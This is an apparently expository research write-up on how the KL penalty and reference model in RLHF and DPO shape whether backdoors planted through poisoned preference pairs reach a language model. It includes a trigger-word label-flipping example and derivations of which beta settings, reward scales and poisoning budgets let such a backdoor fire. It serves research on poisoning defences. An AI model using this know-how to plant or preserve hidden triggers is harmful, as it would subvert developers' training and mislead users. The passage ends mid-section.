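# KL Penalties and Reference Models in Preference-Poisoning Experiments

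## Preference tuning, the KL penalty and preference-data backdoors

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce responses that people, or models standing in for people, rank above the alternatives. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and has trained on example answers, and it shapes much of what users notice in a chatbot, such as its tone and what it refuses to do. The training data consists of comparison pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Hired annotators, users and public datasets supply many of these pairs. Someone who controls a small part of the data can try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or feature, called the trigger, appears in a prompt.

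The number of preference pairs the attacker controls only partly determines whether the backdoor reaches the finished model. Most preference-tuning methods also penalise the model for moving away from a frozen earlier version of itself. The size of that penalty affects the outcome too, and it varies a good deal between experiments.

### The stages of RLHF

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) developed the core method for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave it its now-familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, part of the project that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. As Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people now use the term for several overlapping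 methods. Here RLHF means the pipeline with a separate reward model, and "preference tuning" covers both that pipeline and the direct methods described below.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts.

Next, a model, usually the SFT model, generates several responses to each prompt, and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

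Those pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly build it from the SFT model by swapping the last layer for one that outputs a score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

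where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip; a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler picks the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made:

$$L_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

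The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to every reward to make the human-written demonstrations average zero.

The last stage trains the language model itself, called the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely, while limiting the size of each update. This stage uses no human labels, and the 31,000 or so prompts in InstructGPT's PPO dataset had none. The annotators' judgments, right or wrong, therefore reach the policy only through the reward model.

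### The PPO objective and its KL term

If PPO maximised the reward and nothing else, the policy could wander anywhere. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model, a frozen checkpoint that is usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's:

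$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero for two identical distributions. If the reference model picks each of two answers half the time and the policy always picks the first, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence in the objective.

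Nobody can sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate the divergence from the responses the policy happens to generate. Each response earns $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)]$, and the log ratio splits into one term per token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) has a tiny worked case. The prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would", three tokens to which the reference model gives log probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. After one update the policy gives them −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and +0.6351, which add up to 0.261. Suppose the reward model scores the response at 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the starting value in the code that Hugging Face was reproducing. The response then earns 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261, or about 0.36. The charge falls on "would", whose probability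 has nearly doubled, and the two tokens that became less likely bring a small credit. (Hugging Face's listing adds the penalty to the score; the published formulas subtract it, as here.)

Published versions of the objective differ, so a KL coefficient copied from one paper may not have the same effect in another. To train their main models, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, which, like the KL penalty, favours old behaviour. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human feedback with feedback from AI labelers, weights the reward by $1-\beta$ and the divergence by $\beta$. This nearly matches the standard formula when $\beta$ is small, but a $\beta$ of 0.5 here equals a $\beta$ of 1 in the standard one.

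### Why the penalty exists

A reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, which comes mostly from the SFT model or something close to it. Its scores for text unlike that are extrapolations, and because PPO searches for high scores, it finds text whose extrapolated score is too high. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, calls this reward overoptimisation and describes the result as nonsensical text that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues expected that, without a constraint, the policy would produce incoherent continuations even with a reward they knew exactly, a classifier of positive sentiment.

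Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the KL term to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single favoured answer. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the pull towards the reference model to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style. None of these purposes concerns security. Developers choose $\beta$ for other reasons, so any protection the penalty gives against poisoned preferences is a side effect.

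There is also evidence that the KL coefficient itself has less effect than one might think. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against one reward model and judged them with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for human opinion. Across several KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The paper notes that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters, but it is still a good reason to distinguish the coefficient used in a run from the realised KL, which is the finished policy's divergence from the reference model.

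Many papers call this penalty a KL "constraint". *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a relaxed form of a constraint that confines the policy to a region around the reference model. A true constraint would cap the policy's distance from the reference model, whereas a penalty only reduces the objective as that distance grows, so a large enough reward will outweigh it. An attacker who can make the reward model very confident about the trigger therefore directly counteracts the penalty.

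### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective above and removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument is short. For any reward function the penalised objective has an exact best policy $\pi^*$, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

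$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the policy under training for $\pi^*$ and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

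$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the policy's log ratio to the reference model. Gradient descent raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the gradient from each pair shrinks as the policy learns to rank that pair correctly.

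When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both log ratios are zero and the implied preference on every pair is 50%. The coefficient $\beta$ then determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a label. To reach an implied preference of 73%, the gap between the two log ratios has to be 1 nat at $\beta = 1$ and 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ thus keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in PPO, but it does so by reducing the gap needed to fit each label.

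The DPO loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. DPO also generates no responses during training, so the realised KL is unknown unless someone samples from the policy and measures it. The original method keeps $\beta$ and the reference model fixed throughout training, but Lee and colleagues, among others, have since proposed variants that adjust one or the other.

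### Planting a backdoor in preference data

Suppose a developer's labelers prefer short answers to rambling ones. An attacker who contributes some of the preference pairs appends an invented word, "marrowby", to a few prompts and flips the labels on those pairs.

| | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | How do I boil an egg? | Two plain sentences | A page of digressions |
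| Poisoned pair | How do I boil an egg? marrowby | A page of digressions | Two plain sentences |

If the attack works, the finished model answers briefly in ordinary use but rambles whenever "marrowby" appears, even on subjects the attacker's data didn't cover. Its answers look normal in tests that don't include the word.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) builds its attack on this plan, using comparisons between harmless and harmful responses. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels the model's responses but cannot write the responses. In the PPO stage the reward model does the scoring, so the attacker can influence that stage only through the poisoned pairs the reward model learned from. The backdoor therefore has to get through two steps, reward model training and then PPO.

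First, the reward model has to learn to score the good response above the bad one on a prompt $p$, and below it on $p + t$, where $t$ is the trigger. This is easy to check by counting how often the reward model orders test pairs correctly with and without the trigger.

The next step is transfer, in which the backdoor passes from the poisoned data, or from a reward model that learned it, into the policy's behaviour. For this to happen, the trigger has to appear during PPO training, which is why Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in that stage. The policy also has to produce the target behaviour occasionally, because the reward model can only reward outputs it is given. Finally, the extra reward has to outweigh the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. Rando and Tramèr found transfer much harder than poisoning the reward model, so a compromised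 reward model is weak evidence that the policy is compromised too.

DPO combines reward modelling and policy optimisation in one step. Its loss directly raises the probability of the attacker's preferred response, so the attacker does not need to poison a separate reward model, and the policy does not need to produce the target behaviour by chance during training. The reference model, $\beta$ and the clean preference pairs still limit the attack.

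### Measuring an attack, and the trouble with thresholds

The poisoning rate is the share of preference pairs that the attacker controls, so it should be reported with the total number of pairs. Rando and Tramèr ran the reward-model and PPO stages on harmlessness comparisons alone, roughly 42,000 pairs, so a 5% rate meant about 2,100 poisoned pairs. Adding an equal number of clean helpfulness comparisons would lower the rate to 2.5% with the same 2,100 poisoned pairs.

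The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the tuned policy shows the target behaviour, as judged by a human or an automatic judge. It means little without two baselines: the same policy on the same prompts without the trigger, and a policy trained on clean data on prompts with the trigger. Not every study reports an attack success rate. Rando and Tramèr instead used a clean reward model to score the policy's responses to 224 test prompts, removing the trigger from the text before scoring, and compared the average reward with and without the trigger in the prompt. A drop in average reward is hard to compare with a success rate.

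Rando and Tramèr find that a backdoor needs a poisoning rate of about 5% to survive into a policy trained with PPO. That threshold comes from a pipeline with a particular KL coefficient, which they mention adjusting, among other settings, to stop their models from producing degenerate text. The backdoor may need more poison if a developer uses a heavier KL penalty, and less if the penalty is lighter, in which case the published threshold would make the developer's pipeline look safer than it is. This assumes that the penalty is what limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. A run with a small optimisation budget (a low learning rate, few steps, a single epoch) may end long before the penalty matters, so two experiments with very different values of $\beta$ could yield the same threshold.

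## How far a given penalty lets poisoned preferences move a model

For an idealised training run, we can use simple algebra to calculate how far a given KL coefficient lets a policy move from the reference model. A real run may stop before reaching that point.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

The closed-form best policy behind DPO has a short proof. Fix one prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

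Solving for the reward and substituting it into the objective for that prompt makes the reference model drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The same identity implies that if training stops while the policy is still 3 nats from the optimum, the objective is $3\beta$ below its maximum, which is only 0.3 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

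### Target responses against safe ones

Now take a prompt that contains the trigger and sort the possible responses into two classes, those that show the attacker's target behaviour ($T$) and those that are safe ($S$). Suppose the reward model gives every response in a class the same score, and call the difference between the two scores the reward margin, $m$. Adding up the probabilities in each class gives

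$$\log\frac{\pi^*(T)}{\pi^*(S)} = \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(T)}{\pi_{ref}(S)} + \frac{m}{\beta}$$

Each logarithm is the log-odds of the target, which is zero when the target has a 50% chance and −4.6 when it has a 1% chance. Tuning adds $m/\beta$ to the reference model's log-odds. Only this ratio matters, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model produces the target on 1% of triggered prompts and the margin is 2, equivalent to an 88% preference for the target.

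| $\beta$ | Shift in log-odds, $m/\beta$ | Target responses at the optimum | KL on a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36% | 1.0 nats |
| 0.4 | 5 | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.2 | 10 | 99.6% | 4.6 nats |

With the same poisoned reward model, the backdoor rarely fires at $\beta = 1$ and almost always fires at $\beta = 0.2$. The target's probability reaches 50% at $\beta = m/4.6$, or about 0.43, and most of the change happens close to that value. A study that tests only one coefficient could therefore report complete failure or complete success, and either result would be correct for its own pipeline.

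The last column shows why the penalty fails so abruptly. A policy that always produces the target, keeping the reference model's proportions within that class, diverges by $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, so its penalty never exceeds $4.6\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$ that is 0.92, while the gain in reward is nearly 2. The penalty is lower still if the reference model already favours the target, as a contaminated checkpoint would.

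### What the formula assumes

PPO has to find the optimum, and it learns only from responses that the policy generates. If the reference model produces the target once in a million responses, its log-odds are −13.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 adds 20 to the log-odds, so the formula predicts that the trained policy will almost always produce the target. But if a run samples 50,000 responses to triggered prompts at the initial rate, it has only about a 5% chance of drawing the target even once before the policy begins to shift, so it is very unlikely to reach the predicted optimum.

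Constant rewards within each class are a stronger assumption than they look. Without it, the exact shift is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid T\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid S\big]$$

As $\beta$ falls, the best-scoring responses in each class come to dominate these averages. If rewards within each class are normally distributed, with standard deviations $s_T$ for target responses and $s_S$ for safe ones, the shift becomes $m/\beta + (s_T^2 - s_S^2)/(2\beta^2)$. With the margin still at 2 and $\beta$ at 0.4, standard deviations of 0.5 for target responses and 1 for safe ones cut the shift from 5 to 2.7, and the target's share drops from 60% to 13%. This happens because a reward model that still scores excellent safe answers above mediocre ones lets the policy earn reward by giving better safe answers. If scores vary more among the target responses,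 the difference in spread helps the attacker instead. Average rewards for the two classes are easy to report, but they may predict the shift poorly at small $\beta$.

The formula also treats each prompt as a separate problem. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on clean prompts can suppress the target behaviour on triggered ones, or the behaviour can spread to clean prompts. Extra loss terms, such as the pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues added, would also shift the optimum.

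### A rare trigger costs no more than a common one

It is tempting to think that the penalty falls harder on a backdoor because the backdoor is unusual. It does not. The objective is an average over prompts:

$$\sum_x w_x\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\|\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

where $w_x$ is the share of training prompts equal to $x$. That weight multiplies the reward and the penalty alike, so it cancels when one solves for the best response distribution on $x$. The optimum on a triggered prompt is the same whether the trigger appears in one prompt in ten or one in ten thousand.

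The rarity of triggered prompts does make the movement hard to see. In the $\beta = 0.4$ row of the table, the policy moves 2.1 nats on triggered prompts. If those prompts make up 1% of the total, they raise the average KL by about 0.02 nats, which would be hard to distinguish from the changes that ordinary tuning brings. To find out what the penalty did to the backdoor, an experimenter has to measure realised KL on triggered prompts separately. The same dilution affects pipelines that adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the average KL near a chosen value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Ordinary prompts supply nearly all of that average, so they largely determine the $\beta$ applied to triggered ones.

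A rare trigger gives the policy fewer updates to learn from, so with a small optimisation budget the backdoor may fail to transfer for that reason alone. Such a failure is not evidence that the penalty works as a defence.

### The DPO optimum, and when it is infinite

In DPO the labels take the place of the reward margin. Consider triggered pairs that each set a target response against a safe one, and let $q$ be the share of labels that favour the target. Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which tuning has raised the log-odds of the target response over the safe one, relative to the reference model. The average loss on these pairs is

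$$L(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

It is smallest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = q$, which gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(q)}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Lee and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response wins, and the division by $\beta$ follows from that role. The result also matches the PPO formula, because a reward model that fitted the same labels perfectly would have a margin of $\mathrm{logit}(q)$.

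With $q = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal shift is about 8.5 nats. If the two classes cover all responses, a target that the reference model produced 1% of the time rises to 98%. At $\beta = 1$, the same labels raise it to only 2.3%. If the classes don't cover all responses, both labelled responses can become less likely while a third kind takes their place, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two labelled responses' probabilities.

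In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker flips the label on every pair that contains the trigger, and no clean pair contains it, so $q = 1$ rather than 0.7. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so the optimal $\Delta$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$. The poisoning rate doesn't change this, because ten flipped pairs give the same $q$ as ten thousand.

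$\beta$ still affects how quickly each pair's gradient shrinks. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so it falls to half its starting value once the log-odds have moved 1.1 nats at $\beta = 1$, or 11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the same pairs keep moving the model for much longer. It also makes the initial gradient smaller, though optimisers that rescale gradients, such as RMSProp and Adam, largely cancel that effect. The number of epochs, the learning rate and the influence of clean pairs on shared parameters determine how far the model has moved when training ends. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, flipped the label on every triggered pair and found stronger poisoning at lower $\beta$ and with more epochs.

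The optimum becomes finite again if clean pairs also contain the trigger, as they will when it is a common word. This may push $q$ below one half, in which case the optimal shift is in the opposite direction to the one the attacker wants. A defender who knew the trigger could get the same result by adding correctly labelled pairs that contain it.

When labels are flipped consistently, $\beta$ sets a finite limit on how far the poisoned preferences can move the model in PPO, but not by itself in DPO. As in DPO, a reward model trained only on flipped triggered pairs has no finite optimal margin. But its training stops before PPO begins, so PPO works with a fixed, finite margin, which is divided by $\beta$.

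### How many poisoned pairs an attacker needs

The formulas so far take the margin or the label share as given. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many invented comparison pairs an attacker must add to $\bar n$ clean ones to bring the tuned policy within a set tolerance of a chosen target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker knows the clean data, the reference model and the learning algorithm, and can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. Rewards are linear in those features and policies are log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is linear in the features up to a normalising constant.

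Their learner also adds a ridge penalty of weight $\lambda$, which the standard losses lack. In reward modelling it pulls the parameters towards zero, and in DPO it pulls the policy's parameters towards those of the reference model. The penalty keeps the best fit finite even when every label agrees, so the number of pairs needed is well defined.

In RLHF, the reward an attacker needs to reach a given target policy $\pi^\dagger$ is proportional to $\beta$. Setting $r = \beta\log(\pi^\dagger/\pi_{ref})$ turns the penalised objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^\dagger)$, which the target policy maximises. In the two-class case, the margin must equal $\beta$ times the desired shift in log-odds, which is the earlier formula solved for $m$.

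Nika and colleagues then bound the number of pairs needed to create this reward. With no clean data, at most $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.28$ pairs, rounded up, are needed, where $\omega^\dagger$ contains the parameters of the required reward. Those parameters scale with $\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ quadruples the bound. With clean data, the bound has two parts. One grows with $\beta^2$ and with the square of the target policy's KL divergence from the reference model, less a small tolerance. The other depends on the clean data but not on $\beta$. This second part is proportional to $\bar n$ in the theorem, but the proof in the appendix ends with $\bar n^2$, so its exact growth is unclear.

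These are upper bounds, so some attack of that size is guaranteed to work, but a smaller one might work too. Raising $\beta$ weakens the attacker's guarantee but does not guarantee the developer that smaller attacks will fail.

The DPO results also include a lower bound, which does not contain $\beta$. With no clean data, the attacker needs at least about $(\lambda/0.28)\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{ref}\|^2$ pairs, less an allowance for tolerance, where the norm is the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's. $\beta$ drops out because the attacker designs the pairs. If $\beta$ is ten times smaller, the attacker can choose responses whose features differ ten times as much, as long as the feature space allows differences that large. An annotator who can only flip labels on existing responses cannot do this. With clean data, the upper bound does contain $\beta$, in a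 factor $\bar n\beta + \lambda$.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. This comparison deserves some suspicion. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the required reward parameters are $\beta$ times the policy's displacement, and the ratio in their theorem levels off near $1/\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would need about a hundred times as many poisoned pairs as RLHF. This gap arises because a ridge penalty of the same weight acts on two quantities of very different size. Standard DPO has no such penalty towards the reference model, and when the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is zero, the lower bound disappears, consistent with the infinite optimum above.

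Nika and colleagues left label flipping to later work, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies it for the same ridge-regularised, log-linear version of DPO. Because $\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z) = z$, flipping a label changes that pair's loss by exactly $\beta$ times the gap between its two log ratios. In a log-linear model, the gradient of this change is $\beta$ times the difference in features, which doesn't depend on the current parameters. The attacker therefore needs to find the fewest flips whose vectors add up to cancel the clean loss's gradient at the target policy. A larger $\beta$ lengthens these vectors, but the clean pairs' gradients are also multiplied by $\beta$, so it has no simple effect on the number of flips.

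*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of label flips an attack needs, and finds that models with fewer feature dimensions may need fewer flips. It assumes that training recovers the optimal reward model and that the attacker knows the structure of the reward function, and its experiments use synthetic data, so its theory can't supply a poisoning threshold for a real language model. It is useful for showing that experiments should record the size of the clean set, the target's distance from the reference model, and any regulariser other than the KL penalty.

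### When the reward has a heavy tail

Under the two-class formula, the penalty substantially limits how far the model moves as long as the margin is modest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some reward functions the penalty can fail to limit the learned reward at all. Here the learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in $t$. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's own responses, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit exceeds that level.

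The construction takes a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses scoring above it to $c/t$. This raises average reward by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence from the reference model is slightly less than $(c/t)\log\big((c/t)/P(t)\big)$, where $P(t)$ is the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. If $P(t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$, then at $t = 1{,}000$ the policy gives 1% of its responses scores above the threshold, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats, and average reward still rises by roughly 10 or more. With an exponential tail, $P(t) = e^{-t}$, the divergence at $t = 1{,}000$ would be about 10 nats, and raising the threshold would not reduce it.

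If the true utility has a light tail, a policy so close to the reference model has almost the same average utility. The learned reward rises sharply but average utility barely improves, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Their result concerns this lack of improvement, not a fall in average utility below the reference model's. They also prove that if the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

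To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found little. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised average reward by only about 0.02. They acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavy tail remains possible.

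A backdoored reward model probably does not meet the heavy-tail condition either. The poisoning that Rando and Tramèr describe teaches the reward model to prefer a whole class of responses when the trigger is present, which raises their scores by a moderate margin. It gives no reason to expect a few responses with enormous scores. This is an inference, because Kwa and colleagues tested only ordinary reward models. An experimenter could check it by plotting rewards on triggered prompts.

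But a light tail offers little protection against the attack. The 99.6% row in the table comes from a reward with only two values, which has the lightest possible tail. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply because it requires the error to be independent of the utility, and poisoned labels make the error largest on the responses with the lowest utility. Kwa and colleagues expect independence to fail even for ordinary reward models.

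Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart and also helps against a backdoor. If a pipeline clips rewards to between $-c$ and $c$, the margin cannot exceed $2c$, so at the optimum the log-odds of the target cannot rise by more than $2c/\beta$. Clipping at 1 limits the shift to 2 nats when $\beta$ is 1, but to 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is enough to make the target likely with almost any reference model.

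## Comparing penalties across experiments and designing a fair sweep

Under the two-class formula, tuning raises the log-odds of the target by the reward margin divided by $\beta$. Papers usually report $\beta$ but not the margin. Even a reader who knows both can misjudge the penalty's strength, because codebases differ in how they add up the KL divergence and in what else they include in the loss. The same coefficient of 0.1 may restrain one policy strongly and another hardly at all.

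### Conventions that change what beta does

Reward scale is the simplest case. If every reward doubles, the objective on a prompt becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) = 2\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})\right)$$

Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because multiplying the whole objective by 2 does not change which policy maximizes it. In the running example, the margin is 2 and the reference model produces the target 1% of the time. Doubling the rewards at $\beta = 0.4$ increases the shift in log-odds from 5 to 10 and the target's share from 60% to 99.6%.

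Developers often rescale rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the pretrained model, and Hugging Face describes how the code does this with a fixed gain and bias. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 3, normalising would cut the margin from 2 to 0.67. At $\beta = 0.4$, the shift would then fall from 5 to 1.7 and the target's share at the optimum would fall from 60% to about 5%, although the poisoned data are the same.

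The same code also rescales rewards a second time by whitening, which divides them by their standard deviation within each minibatch. Because the code whitens after adding the KL penalty to each token's reward, it scales the score and the penalty by the same factor and preserves their ratio. If it whitened only the scores, the ratio would vary between minibatches, and the penalty would be heavier relative to the scores in minibatches with many triggered prompts, where scores spread widely.

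Response length matters too. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the TRL training library, defines the penalty as $\beta$ times the KL summed over the tokens of a response. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token accumulates 2.7 nats over TRL's default response length of 53 tokens and 25.6 nats over 512. Ordinary changes of style cost more in longer responses for this reason. A backdoor need not, since the choice between complying and refusing can fall within the first few tokens. If an implementation instead averages the KL over tokens and leaves the reward whole, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on 500-token responses has the strength of 0.0002 under the summed convention. (Averaging the whole loss over tokens is harmless, because the divisor cancels.)

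Values of $\beta$ are also not directly comparable between standard DPO and length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by $\beta$. For a pair of 300-token responses, a $\beta$ of 30 in the normalised loss equals 0.1 in the standard one. When the two responses differ in length, no single factor converts one $\beta$ to the other.

Discounting can also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, token-level code usually applies the reward model's score at the end of the response but spreads the KL penalty across the tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score that arrives after 500 tokens is discounted to under 1% of its value in the return at the first token, while that token's own penalty counts in full. TRL avoids this with a default discount factor of 1.

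TRL also offers two estimators of the per-token divergence. The default, k1, is the log ratio. The alternative, k3, adds $\pi_{ref}/\pi - 1$, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so the two estimators have the same expected value. However, PPO applies the penalty to each sampled token, and the extra term is largest for tokens the policy makes less likely than the reference does. The extra term therefore changes the gradient, and k1 and k3 runs at $\beta = 0.05$ are different experiments.

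The symbol $\beta$ can mislead. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) weights the divergence by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker penalty.

### Coefficients that move, and losses that share the work

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust $\beta$ during training starts it at 0.15 and aims for a KL of 6 nats over responses of 24 tokens. After each batch it multiplies $\beta$ by

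$$1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\times\frac{n}{10{,}000}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps since the last update. If the KL stays at 7.2 nats or more, $\beta$ grows by about 22% every 10,000 steps and takes roughly 35,000 to double. The starting value therefore describes little of a long run, and a reader needs the whole trajectory of $\beta$ or at least its final value.

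Other losses can also limit how far a model drifts from its reference. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three successive rounds, all with $\beta = 0.1$. In addition to the KL penalty, they used a pretraining loss, whose weight fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third, so the overall restraint on the model probably differed between rounds despite the constant $\beta$.

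Their method complicates the margin as well. It trains one model to score helpfulness, $R$, and another, the cost model, to score harm, $C$, and combines them with a weight $\lambda$ that rises when the policy's responses are too harmful. Working through their equations, and ignoring PPO's clipping, the quantity the policy maximises on each response is

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

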